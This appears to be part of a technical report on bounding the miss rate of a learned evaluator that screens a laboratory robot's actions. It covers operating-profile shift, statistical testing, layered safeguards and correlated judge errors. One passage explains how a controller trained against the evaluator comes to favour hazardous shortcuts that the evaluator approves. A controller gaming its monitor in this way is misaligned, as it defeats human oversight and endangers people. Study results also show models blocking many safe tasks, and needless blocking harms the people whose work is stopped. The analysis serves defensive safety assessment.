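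Researchers made this point about software in general in 1993. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, wrote in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program is either correct or incorrect for a given input, and that its errors look random only because its surroundings supply the inputs unpredictably. Littlewood and Strigini added in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a reliability figure belongs to a product in a particular environment. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and nobody at the time knew how to convert a figure from one environment to the next.

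### A weighted average over hazard types

Sort the hazardous traces into types. If type i makes up a share wᵢ of them and the evaluator misses a fraction mᵢ of that type, the overall miss rate is

m = Σ wᵢmᵢ.

Suppose the evaluator misses 0.1% of familiar hazardous traces and 10% of unfamiliar ones. If 95% of hazardous traces are familiar, the miss rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%. If only 80% are familiar, it is about 2.1%. The evaluator is the same in both cases, but a team that tested it on the first mix would report less than a third of its miss rate on the second.

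Each mᵢ is also an average. "Unfamiliar hazards" may include foaming containers, which the evaluator always catches, and unlabelled acid, which it always misses, so the 10% holds only for one ratio of the two.

A relay's failure rate also rises with load and temperature, so engineers leave a margin by choosing a relay rated for more than it will carry. Littlewood and Strigini explain why a margin like this doesn't work for software. Its failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so there is no single stress to keep low.

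The miss rate can rise without causing more accidents. At the laboratory robot's demand rate of 0.02 an hour and a 95/5 mix, 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ hazardous actions an hour get past the evaluator. If the robot moves to a site with the same demand rate and an 80/20 mix, the miss rate is 2.1% and 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ get past. A better controller that stopped proposing most of the familiar hazards could also shift the mix to 80/20. The miss rate would still be 2.1%, but only 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ hazardous actions an hour would get past, slightly fewer than with the original mix. A team should therefore track the demand rate for each hazard type, multiply it by the miss rate for that type, and add up the results, instead of watching the overall miss rate alone.

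### What moves the rate

A robot that moves from the teaching laboratory to the chemical store meets known hazards in new proportions, which breaks the assumption that the weights wᵢ are constant. It may also meet a type of hazard that was absent from the test, in which case the sum lacks a term. The National Academies regard such novelty as inevitable in open environments. They add that even defining what a model's training data cover is hard, because every camera image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel.

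The trace can change even when the scene doesn't. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review by the head of the company STATE16, describes a warehouse robot with an out-of-date map. At 1.2 metres a second, the robot needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a margin, but an obstructed view leaves only 0.8 metres of reliable clearance. The instruction to move to a pallet passes a check, and a low-level controller that treats the map as correct also accepts the command. Similarly, a drifting camera or a stale task log can raise mᵢ for a hazard that the evaluator used to catch.

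A new robot controller can change the weights and the miss rates at the same time, because it proposes different hazardous actions and may describe the same pour in different words. Miss rates measured on the old controller's plans apply to the new controller only if its plans are equally easy for the evaluator to judge.

After a vendor's update or an edit to the prompt, the evaluator passes a different set of traces, so the measured mᵢ no longer apply. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that any retraining requires revalidating the whole system, because engineers can't work out in detail which outputs it will affect. An update that improves average performance can still create a new weakness. Littlewood and Strigini say that, for software in general, a bad repair can cause an unbounded loss of reliability.

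If the model samples its words at random, the same trace can get different verdicts. The evaluator then passes trace t with some probability e(t), and the miss rate is the average of e(t) over the operating profile. That average is still well defined, and a test with one verdict per independent trace still estimates it. But a single correct verdict no longer shows that the evaluator will always judge that trace correctly. If it misses a certain pour one time in five, it will catch that pour in a single test 80% of the time, but a controller that submits the same pour five times has a 67% chance of getting it approved at least once.

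The most damaging change comes from training or selecting a controller to pass the evaluator. Suppose each round of training halves the frequency of every action that the evaluator flags. Out of 1,000 hazardous actions at the start, the evaluator catches 994 and misses six. After ten rounds, about one of the 994 remains, along with all six that the evaluator misses, so the miss rate has risen from 0.6% to 86%. The robot is still much safer than it was, and no more hazardous actions get through than before.

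But training can also reward the six, because a hazardous shortcut that earns a "safe" verdict finishes the task, and it may then become more common. If such shortcuts increase by half in each round, the six become about 350 after ten rounds, and nearly 60 times as many hazardous actions get through. The measured miss rate was based on hazardous traces that arise without regard to the evaluator's errors, whereas this training favours traces that exploit them. Lohn makes the same distinction between nature and an attacker, noting that the "snow will not change the way it falls" to confuse a classifier. A controller trained on an evaluator's verdicts will change its behaviour in ways that confuse the evaluator, even though nobody intends an attack.

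### Ordinary software has no failure rate either

The lack of a fixed failure rate does not by itself rule out certifying a learned evaluator, even though a SIL sets a failure rate. The conventional software in certified safety controllers has no fixed failure rate either. It fails systematically, and IEC 61508 deals with this by prescribing how developers must specify, write, review and test it.

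Those techniques begin with a complete specification. A guard on a machine can be specified in one sentence, such as "when the gate opens, cut the power within a stated time." A specification for the evaluator would have to list every combination of substances, containers and bystanders that makes a pour hazardous, and a team that could write that list would have little need for a learned model. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) point out in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that a model takes its classes from training data rather than a specification, so what it learns may differ from what its designers wanted.

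The techniques also assume code that people can review. An engineer can read a conventional program line by line, trace each line to a requirement and check that the tests have run every branch. A neural network's behavior depends on a very large set of numbers that nobody can read this way. Branch coverage also means little, because the network runs much the same arithmetic for every trace. A single test trace can execute nearly all the code while revealing almost nothing about how the network will evaluate the next one.

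Mohseni and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found about 40% of the software methods in the car standard ISO 26262 do not apply to machine learning. The rest are still useful. A developer can control versions, record where the training data came from and review the ordinary code that assembles the trace. But the methods that don't apply include those meant to show that the software does what it should.

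Even for ordinary software, it is doubtful how much the prescribed techniques prove. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following its practices for a given SIL shows about the finished system. They regard good practice as evidence that software may contain no faults at all, but not as evidence for any particular failure rate above zero.

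An assessor can reasonably assign some probability that a short, carefully reviewed program, such as a guard controller's, is perfect, and a perfect program has a failure rate of zero under every operating profile. A learned evaluator that has missed even one hazard in testing is certainly not perfect, so its developers can't use this argument, which is the only one that makes the operating profile irrelevant. They have to rely much more on testing.

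### The limits of testing, then and now

Butler and Finelli wanted to know whether testing could replace the other evidence for aircraft software. If a program fails with probability p on each input and receives K inputs an hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−Kpt).

A program that just meets a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait is still 114 years.

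Fixing each fault as it appears still leaves too much testing to do. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures of a command-and-control system and found that nearly twelve times as much testing raised the mean time to failure less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the frequent faults first, so the rare ones remain. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A learned evaluator probably also has many kinds of miss that are each rare, so fixing the ones already found may do little to prevent the rest.

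Both papers mainly address much stricter targets than a laboratory robot needs. Butler and Finelli reserve "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ an hour and call rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ moderate, a range that includes the robot's limits of 10⁻⁵ for SIL 1 and 10⁻⁶ for SIL 2. They also describe an exception that fits the evaluator well. Testing takes less time than use would if inputs are rare in use but quick to test. At one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the 1.14 million years become 16 days.

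The laboratory robot's evaluator faces a demand every 50 hours. If it needs ten seconds per verdict, one computer can run the 59,914 hazardous traces for SIL 2 in a week. Butler and Finelli warn that checking whether each answer is right often takes longer than running the program. At five minutes per trace, labelling would take one person about two and a half years, which is expensive but something a company can afford.

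In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini denied having set a universal limit, though others often credited them with one of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. They wrote that faster computers had made it easier to run enough tests, so more of the doubt now concerned the test equipment and how to decide which answers are correct. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also recognises that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

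Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a system work for a time t₀ without failure should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of working for a further time t. For this observer, the system has an even chance of running for another t₀ without failure. The same formula applies roughly to traces. A laboratory robot working 2,000 hours a year meets about 40 hazards, so for a 95% chance of a year without a miss, the evaluator must first judge about 760 hazardous traces without one. For the same chance across ten such robots, it must judge about 7,600.

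All these figures assume that p is constant. Butler and Finelli mention in a footnote that a changing p would make the problem even harder, because testers would have to estimate it again for each moment of interest. For the evaluator, this problem matters more than the million years of testing. A SIL 1 or SIL 2 test is feasible, but its result applies only to the profile, controller and evaluator version that the team used. Several methods try to make the result less dependent on these conditions, but each requires some other assumption.

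### Allowing for a k-fold increase

The simplest bound on the new miss rate requires only the formula for m. If no hazard type's share grows more than k-fold, each new weight is at most kwᵢ, so the new miss rate is at most Σ kwᵢmᵢ, which is k times the old one. In the example, unfamiliar hazards go from 5% to 20% of the total, so k is 4 and the bound is 2.4%, compared with a true rate of 2.1%.

The same reasoning applies to hourly frequencies. If no hazard type occurs more than k times as often as before, hazardous actions get through at most k times as often as before. This bound covers changes in both the demand rate and the mix of hazard types.

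A designer can allow for a fourfold increase in the failure rate from the start by requiring a rate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ in testing, which keeps the evaluator within the SIL 1 limit of 5 × 10⁻⁴. Demonstrating the lower rate takes about 24,000 hazardous traces without a miss, instead of 5,990.

Rare types of scene make k hard to justify. If an audit of 1,000 hazardous scenes finds one with an unlabelled container, the true share could be as high as 4.7 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, so k must be nearly five just to cover the uncertainty in the count. If a type doesn't appear in the test at all, no finite k is large enough.

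### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian assessor needs a prior, a probability distribution over possible miss rates, before the test starts. Few assessors could justify a full distribution. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that standard "neutral" priors add unjustified assumptions, which can make the result dangerously optimistic when failures are rare.

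*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) explains that conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that a probability is below 0.001. The method then searches all the priors that agree with this belief and uses the one that gives the worst result.

The calculation is short for a simple case. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 0.1%, and the claim to be supported is a miss rate of at most 0.2%. The worst prior puts the 90% exactly at 0.1%, where a faultless test is least likely within the permitted range, and the other 10% just above 0.2%. After n traces without a miss, the odds in favour of the claim are

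9 × (0.999 / 0.998)ⁿ.

They reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence, at about 750 traces. Without the prior belief, the team would need about 1,500.

If the claimed failure rate were 0.1%, no amount of testing would raise confidence above 90%. The worst prior would put the remaining 10% of the probability just above 0.1%, where no test could distinguish it from the rest. An assessor must therefore start with a belief about a rate lower than the one claimed.

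According to *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, the published theorems assume independent trials and a constant operating profile. The method is therefore conservative about the assessor's beliefs but takes the profile as given. The same is true of the failure model in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), which derives the worst-case probability that software will run without failure in future.

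*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, introduces an extended model for software changes. The model has two unknown failure rates, one before the change and one after, and uses the assessor's knowledge of how they are related. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes later work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, which assumes the new version is an improvement and uses the old version's safe operation as evidence that the new one is safe.

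If an assessor is 95% confident that the old evaluator met its limit and 95% confident that the update made it no worse, the confidence that the new one meets the limit may be as low as 90%. The second 95% is harder to justify, especially when a vendor doesn't say what it changed. Past harmless updates give only modest support. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini, an observer with no prior knowledge who has seen n successes in n trials should put the chance of another at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight harmless updates, the chance that the ninth is also harmless is therefore 90%.

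### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods set the evaluator's threshold from the ranks of its scores, without a prior. The team collects n hazardous traces, computes the evaluator's hazard score for each, and sets the threshold at the lowest score. The evaluator then misses a new hazardous trace only if that trace scores lower than all n. If the new trace is exchangeable with the others, meaning that every order of the n + 1 traces is equally likely, the chance of a miss is at most 1/(n + 1).

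With 1,999 hazardous traces, the chance of a miss is at most 1 in 2,000, the SIL 1 limit for the laboratory robot. This conformal bound is an average over all the sets of traces that the team might have drawn. If the scores are continuous, about 37% of those sets give a threshold whose true miss rate is above 1 in 2,000. An assessor who wants 95% confidence that the team's particular threshold meets the limit needs roughly three times as many traces, which is why the earlier test required 5,990. The guarantee also doesn't cover false alarms, and a threshold at the lowest of 1,999 scores may stop a large share of harmless tasks.

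Exchangeability allows some dependence between traces, but it fails when the new trace comes from another site or another controller. Calculating a separate threshold for each hazard type partly solves this. Because the hazard type isn't known in use, the evaluator has to apply the lowest threshold to every trace. This keeps the chance of a miss within the limit for each type, and hence for any mix of types. The method needs 1,999 traces per type for SIL 1 and causes even more false alarms. Within each type, new traces must still resemble the old ones.

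### Testing away from the training data

Lohn proposes measuring how the model performs when use differs from the test, rather than assuming the two will be alike. He suggests adding a third class of SIL to the per-hour and per-demand ones. Certifiers would define levels of distance from the training data, such as "near-distribution", "somewhat" and "far" out of distribution. For each level, they would estimate how often the system will receive such inputs and set the performance it must achieve on them.

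The overall miss rate is again a weighted average, this time over distance from the training data instead of hazard type. Suppose that 90% of hazardous traces resemble the training data, 8% are near it and 2% are far from it, with miss rates of 0.1%, 1% and 20% respectively. The overall miss rate is then 0.57%, and the far traces account for 70% of the misses. A test that used only traces resembling the training data would have measured a miss rate of 0.1%.

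Lohn supports the idea with an experiment on five image classifiers that are now very old. He degraded 1,000 photographs in ten ways, including blur, darkness and patches that hid part of the picture, at ten strengths each. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, although the shape of the decline varied. Many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch hiding the same area. He also cites tests in which a speech recogniser's word error rate rose from 3% on clearly read text to 43% in simulated noise, while human listeners' rose from 5% to 31%. He concludes from such results that learned models are less brittle than their reputation suggests.

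That conclusion is hard to apply to a safety target. Average accuracy on a thousand photographs can fall smoothly even if the verdict on each photograph flips abruptly at some point. The experiment was also too small to show what happens to failure rates far below 1%, such as the 0.05% at which a SIL 1 evaluator has to work. An image's distance from the training images also need not match how hard it is to judge. A dim photograph of an empty bucket is far from the training images but easy to judge correctly, while a bucket of clear acid may look exactly like a bucket of water. Lohn recognises that numerical distances may not be the most useful and that certifiers may have to define the levels by judgement.

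He also explains that detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing over control isn't enough, because a car without a steering wheel can't hand over to a sleeping passenger. The laboratory robot can wait at a hold point with the bottle upright, so a detector of unfamiliar scenes would be useful if it worked. But Mohseni and colleagues caution that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence when their inputs shift. They mention one method of estimating uncertainty that needed 128 passes through the model for each decision.

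### Provable probabilistic safety

To prove that a system's average failure rate is below their threshold θ, He and colleagues divide the scenarios into a region where formal methods can show that no failure occurs and a remainder that needs statistics. For the remainder, the condition is

measured failure rate + behaviour gap + sampling gap + profile gap < θ.

The behaviour gap is the difference between how the system acts in the test and how it acts in use. The sampling gap comes from testing a limited number of scenarios, and the profile gap comes from drawing those scenarios from an estimated distribution instead of the real one. The tests described so far deal only with the sampling gap.

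The paper's simplest bound on the profile gap uses the largest difference between the two distributions and ignores where the failures lie. In the two-type example, it therefore allows for the evaluator missing all of the 15% of hazardous traces that have moved from familiar to unfamiliar. The bound on the miss rate becomes 15.6%, compared with 2.4% from the factor k. To keep the profile gap below the whole SIL 1 limit, a team would have to know the mix of hazards to within 0.05 percentage points. He and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds need more research.

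But unlike any factor k, the crude bound can cover hazard types that are missing from the test. If these types make up at most 0.02% of hazardous actions, they add at most 0.02 percentage points to the miss rate, even if the evaluator misses all of them. The team can estimate their share by fixing its list of hazard types and then checking whether new hazards fit it. To show that fewer than 1 in 2,000 hazards fall outside the list, the team needs 5,990 real hazards that all fit, which would take one robot 34 years of continuous work. A simulator can't shorten this time, because it produces only the hazards that somebody has programmed.

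He and colleagues describe their paper as a roadmap, and it doesn't prove such a bound for any robot. For now, an assessor can use it as a checklist and ask the developer for a number for each of the three gaps. The developer will often have one only for sampling.

### Which changes the methods cover

| Cause of change | Methods that cover it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Known hazards in a new mix | Factor k; lowest conformal threshold; Lohn's levels with new frequencies | Miss rates within each type or level stay the same |
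| Hazards of an unlisted type | Profile gap | A justified limit on their share |
| New controller | Factor k per hour | The evaluator judges the new controller's plans as well as the old ones |
| Vendor's update or altered prompt | Conservative Bayesian inference for changes | A justified belief that the change did no harm |
| Random sampling of outputs | All of them | The test uses the same settings and number of attempts as the robot |
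| Controller trained or selected to pass the evaluator | None in advance | |

When the evaluator is updated, a team can often avoid relying on any such belief by keeping a set of labelled hazardous traces that neither it nor the vendor has used for development. It can run the new version on them and calculate a new bound or conformal threshold. The labels remain valid, so retesting mostly takes computing time. But if the team starts choosing among updates by their results on this set, it is selecting versions that do well on those particular traces, and it needs new ones.

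The last row has no method because every method in the table assumes a limit on how far the future can differ from the past, and training against the evaluator removes that limit. If the controller can find one hazardous action that the evaluator always passes, the miss rate can rise to nearly 100%. Training the controller with a different evaluator from the one that will guard the robot helps, but two similar models may pass the same hazards.

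Once training stops and the team freezes the controller, there is again a definite profile of actions to sample from, and the team can measure the evaluator's miss rate on the hazardous actions the controller still proposes. The team can't use the evaluator to find these actions, because it classifies the ones it misses as safe. They have to be identified by people, measurements or a simulator's record of the true state, and after successful training there may be only a handful in many thousands of runs.

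## Combining the evaluator with other safeguards

The laboratory robot's controller proposes 0.02 hazardous pours an hour, and SIL 2 permits 10⁻⁶, so the safeguards together may let through only one in 20,000 of these pours. An evaluator working alone would need a miss rate far below any measured so far, and would have to maintain it as the work changed. Designers can lower that requirement by sharing the job with other safeguards, but how far depends mostly on whether those safeguards fail on the same pours as the evaluator.

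### Safeguards that need no judgement

For collisions and crushing, conventional safety functions can meet the full required safety integrity level without the evaluator. These functions include speed and separation monitoring, such as the laser scanner's slow-down and protective stop, and force limiting, which keeps contact forces too low to injure anyone.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, write the separation rule as

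d ≥ v × T + b.

The clearance must satisfy d ≥ vT + b, where d is the distance between person and robot, v is the highest speed at which they can approach each other, T is the time from sensing to the stop signal, and b is an allowance for braking, for example 1.5 times the longest braking distance. If v is 2 metres a second and the longest braking distance is 0.2 metres, a scanner that responds in 0.1 seconds needs 0.5 metres of clearance. An evaluator that takes three seconds would need 6.3 metres, which few laboratories have.

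If the scanner, controller and brakes reach the required level for a hazard without the evaluator, the evaluator does not need to be credited with reducing that risk. It may trigger additional stops, but it must not be able to cancel the scanner's stops.

### Credit for a factor of ten

IEC 61511, the process-industry standard for safety systems, has a rule for safeguards that were not built to a SIL. A plant's ordinary control system keeps flows and temperatures in range, and engineers often program it to prevent accidents too. The standard lets them count this as a layer of protection, but the risk reduction they claim for it "shall be less than or equal to 10", according to the clause that Ed Marszal reads out in a podcast by the consultancy Kenexis. Marszal is a member of a committee that works on the standard.

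His example is an industrial heater in which liquid flows through tubes in a firebox. If the flow drops, the tubes can overheat and burst. The safety system cuts the fuel, but restarting the heater is slow and expensive, so many plants program the control system to turn the flame down first. An engineer may credit this first step with preventing at most nine in ten of the accidents it is meant to prevent.

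An engineer can claim a factor of at most 10 for a protective layer in the control system, and only if the equipment is capable of that reliability and the plant documents and tests the function, protects it from tampering and manages changes to it. The layer must also be independent of whatever starts the accident. In any one accident sequence, the control system may contain at most two protective layers, or one layer and the fault that started the sequence. Marszal's fault-tree calculations show that two layers sharing only a processor can together reach a factor of 100 but not 1,000. A standby controller doesn't count as a second layer, because it shares firmware and other parts with the main one.

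This rule covers neither robots nor learned models, but a team could realistically test an evaluator against it. A factor of ten corresponds to a miss rate of 10%, which 29 independent hazardous traces without a miss would demonstrate at 95% confidence. The team could run this test for every hazard type and repeat it for each new controller, which would hardly be practical with the 5,990 traces required for SIL 1. Some current judges would still fail the test. JEV missed 36% of the hazards in one of Wang and Gao's collections, which is a factor of less than three.

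The independence condition also rules out using one model to both plan the robot's actions and evaluate them. If the model proposed a hazardous pour because it didn't recognise the acid, it probably won't recognise the acid when it evaluates the pour either. Marszal makes the same point about a flow sensor, which can't protect against an accident that its own failure caused.

The standard sets extra requirements when instruments alone must reduce a risk by a factor of 10,000 or more. According to Kenexis' *when all you eggs are bpcs and sis protection layers*, designers must first reconsider inherently safer designs and safeguards without instruments, then common causes of failure. They may rely on the instruments only as a last resort, and must then quantify the dependencies between them.

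The laboratory robot's factor of 20,000 is above that line, but a safer design could lower it considerably. If switching to an acid-free descaler removed 95% of the hazardous scenes, the demand rate would fall to 0.001 an hour and the required factor to 1,000. Machine-readable tags on the containers could provide a factor of 100 if a tag reader and a simple program blocked 99% of the remaining hazardous pours. The evaluator would then have to provide only a factor of ten.

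Multiplying 100 by ten assumes that the evaluator catches 90% of the pours that the tag reader lets through. Most of those pours will involve containers without a tag, which may also lack a label for the evaluator to read. If the evaluator misses half of the pours that reach it, the two safeguards give a combined factor of 200 instead of 1,000. The 29 test traces therefore have to be pours that the tag reader failed to block.

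Scanners and force sensors don't help here, because the pour is slow, gentle and possibly far from anyone. *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, a July 2026 opinion article in EHS Today, describes a similar accident from 2018, when a robot in a New Jersey warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. The robot had worked as designed, but its safety system didn't account for what it was carrying. A gas detector could start an extraction fan, but only after the gas had formed. For an untagged container, the evaluator may be the only safeguard that can act before the pour.

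### Rules that a program checks

The tag reader's program applies a written rule. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, the rule could be

G ¬(bleach in bucket ∧ acid in bucket),

which means that at every moment (G), it is not the case (¬) that the bucket holds both bleach and (∧) acid. A program can step through a plan and check the rule at each step. It gives the same answer every time, and a chemist can review the rule. The check can still fail if nobody wrote a rule for the hazard, if the formula doesn't express what its author meant, or if the program has the wrong information about what is in the bucket.

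*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such rules to evaluate robot controllers in household simulators. Language models first translated safety rules from English into formulas, and a program checked whether each formula was logically equivalent to a reference formula. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded on 84.5%, GPT-5.5 on 71.4% and the much smaller Qwen3-14B on 29.1%. These errors matter less than errors during operation because engineers can correct them before the robot runs. The results are still a good reason not to let a model write its own rules without review while the robot is running.

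SENTINEL then checks plans and finally simulated runs. It samples several runs per task, merges them into a tree of possible futures and checks every branch. GPT-5.5's plans were safe in 89.9% of cases, and its simulated runs in 67.3%. The two stages used different simulators and tasks, so the drop can't be attributed to execution alone. But some hazards, such as a lighted candle that ends up close to paper, appear only in the runs, so a safeguard that checks only the plan will miss them.

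Zhan and colleagues compared their checker with a language-model judge, Claude Opus 4.7. The judge labelled 95% of the safe runs correctly but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones. The missed runs include some that the judge called unsafe for the wrong reason. A runtime evaluator would have stopped the robot in those runs, so the judge's miss rate in this report's sense would be lower. The robot's controller was also Claude Opus 4.7, which may have made the judge less accurate than a different model. The comparison also favours the checker because the study defines safety through formulas, so the checker isn't penalised for missing a hazard that has no formula.

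When the controller revised its plans using violations found by the checker, the share of safe runs improved by 10.8%, compared with 5.2% when it used the judge's feedback. Zhan and colleagues say that their method gives no formal guarantee, because it checks only the runs it has sampled. The method also relies on the simulator to determine whether statements like "acid in bucket" are true. On a real robot, that information has to come from a record, a sensor or a learned vision model.

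*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which leaves more of the work to a language model. The model reads the command and descriptions of the scene, the user and the robot, and lists the hazards it finds. A program matches each hazard to a template written by people and applies fixed rules. It rejects the task if a severe hazard can't be prevented, defers to a person if critical information or a template is missing, and otherwise authorises the task. It then compiles a contract for each authorised task, with conditions that must hold throughout, conditions to check before particular actions, and conditions that halt the robot. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues tested SafeGate on 230 written tasks.

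In the table, a blocked task is one that the system rejected or deferred. SELP and RoboGuard are earlier systems that check tasks against constraints and can't defer them.

| System | Unsafe tasks authorised, of 100 | Safe tasks blocked, of 83 |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate (with GPT-4o) | 0 | 6 (7%) |
| GPT-4o alone | 0 | 40 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 0 | 73 (88%) |
| SELP | 26 | 12 (14%) |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 (25%) |

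GPT-4o alone also authorised no unsafe tasks, so on this benchmark the rules made the model block fewer safe tasks but did not make it measurably safer. With no misses in 100 tasks, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3%. SafeGate blocked 7% of safe tasks, about 12 times the rate the laboratory's staff would tolerate.

SafeGate's weak point is its last rule, which authorises a task if nothing has triggered a rejection or a deferral, even when the language model has failed to list a hazard. The benchmark also included ambiguous tasks, for which the right response was to ask for more information. SafeGate deferred on 28% of them and GPT-4o alone on 91%, so the rules may have removed some useful caution along with the excess. A bucket of unidentified liquid presents the same kind of ambiguity.

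In *RoboSafe* (2025), a vision-language model describes what the camera shows and writes safety conditions as short lines of code, which a Python interpreter runs before each action. Some conditions check the current scene, such as whether there is a fork in the microwave, and block the action if it is unsafe. Others check sequences of actions, such as whether the stove is turned off within two steps of being turned on, and add any missing step to the plan.

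The study averaged results over three robot agents in simulation:

| Safeguard | Hazardous instructions carried out | Safe instructions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 96% |
| AgentSpec (rules written by people) | 66% | 91% |
| ThinkSafe (a model judges each action) | 7.6% | 24% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89% |

The hand-written rules rarely blocked safe actions but missed most hazards, while the model that judged actions directly stopped nearly everything. RoboSafe did much better than either on the two measures together. Its miss rate is probably a little above 4.8%, because the unguarded agents failed to carry out 16% of the hazardous instructions anyway, and dividing 4.8% by the remaining 84% gives 5.7%. Many of these instructions also name the danger, such as pouring water on a laptop, whereas the laboratory robot has to find it in the scene. On longer tasks with a required order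 of steps, only 37% of plans were safe with RoboSafe, up from 10% without it.

*RoboSafe* also describes a memory that grows in use. The system stores a new condition if its code runs without an error, but such code can still check for the wrong thing. A team would also have to freeze this memory before testing.

### Two evaluators and their shared misses

Adding a second evaluator can lower the miss rate if either evaluator can stop the robot. If each misses 2% of hazardous pours and their misses are unrelated, both would miss the same pour in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of cases, just within the SIL 1 limit of 0.05%.

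Engineers correct for common causes by assuming that a share β of each safeguard's failures also affects the other. With a miss rate of m for each evaluator, the pair's miss rate is about

βm + ((1 − β)m)².

If a fifth of the misses are shared, the pair's miss rate is 0.4% + 0.026%, or about 0.43%, more than ten times the rate for independent evaluators. Shared misses account for nearly all of it, and adding evaluators with the same blind spot can't reduce them. To meet the SIL 1 limit, the pair could share at most about one miss in 200.

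The table extends the calculation to false alarms. Each evaluator has a 2% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, and the "shared" columns assume that a fifth of errors affect all evaluators at once.

| Arrangement | Misses, independent | Misses, shared | False alarms, independent | False alarms, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Two, either can stop the robot | 0.04% | 0.43% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
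| Three, any can stop the robot | 0.0008% | 0.40% | 5.9% | 5.1% |
| Three, majority decides | 0.12% | 0.48% | 0.12% | 0.48% |

When errors are shared, majority voting has a miss rate almost ten times the SIL 1 limit. Its appeal is that it misses only slightly more than the pair does, while its false-alarm rate fits the laboratory's budget of 0.6%.

A fifth is a realistic value. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. They calculate that the ten provide about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. For two evaluators that each miss 2%, a correlation of 0.21 gives a joint miss rate of

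0.02² + 0.21 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.45%,

close to the 0.43% above. This is only an indication, since misses of robot hazards may be more or less correlated than the errors in that study.

Choosing better models or different suppliers may not make evaluators' errors much more independent. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the accurate frontier judges they tested, including judges from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that errors correlate more between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. Its main measure, how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong, works for multiple-choice questions. But two evaluators that both miss a hazard have necessarily given the same verdict, "safe", so a team has to count how often both miss a hazard instead.

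A second evaluator may repeat the first one's errors even if it is a different kind of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, including one called Jev. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even with more reasoning effort, and combining the two kinds in a cascade gained little.

Testing the pair takes as many traces as testing a single evaluator with the same target. For SIL 1, that is 5,990 hazardous traces without a joint miss. Testing the second evaluator only on the traces that the first one missed requires collecting about as many. If the first evaluator misses 2% of hazardous traces, the second may miss at most 2.5% of those, and to show this it must judge 119 of them without a miss. Collecting 119 such traces at a rate of 2% takes about 5,950 hazardous traces.

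Giving the second safeguard different information is more promising. Two models that read the same task log will both miss a descaler that nobody recorded, however differently they were trained, but a pH probe in the bucket would detect it.

### When the evaluator is unsure

An evaluator can also abstain by returning "unsure" and leaving the decision to a person. Suppose it would otherwise miss ten of 100 hazardous pours, but abstains on eight of those ten. If the reviewer recognises six of the eight as hazardous, the miss rate falls from 10% to 4%. If the evaluator is instead confidently wrong about eight and abstains on only two, the miss rate can't fall below 8%, even with a perfect reviewer. Abstention therefore helps only with errors where the evaluator's output shows some uncertainty. A team can measure this by checking what share of the misses in its test traces had scores near the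 threshold.

People's attention limits how often an evaluator can abstain. In the SafeGate study, GPT-4o on its own deferred on 48% of the safe tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 80%. At 20 tasks an hour and GPT-4o's rate, the laboratory's staff would get almost ten needless questions an hour, or about 480 for every hazardous pour. Few people would still check the bucket after that many. At SafeGate's rate of 4.8%, they would get about one an hour, or 48 per hazardous pour.

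When information is missing, SafeGate generates a specific question and can repeat the hazard analysis with the answer. A person who is asked "What is in the grey bucket?" knows what to find out and is less likely to approve the action by habit than if asked "Continue?" The person may take minutes to reply, so the robot needs a hold point where it can wait safely.

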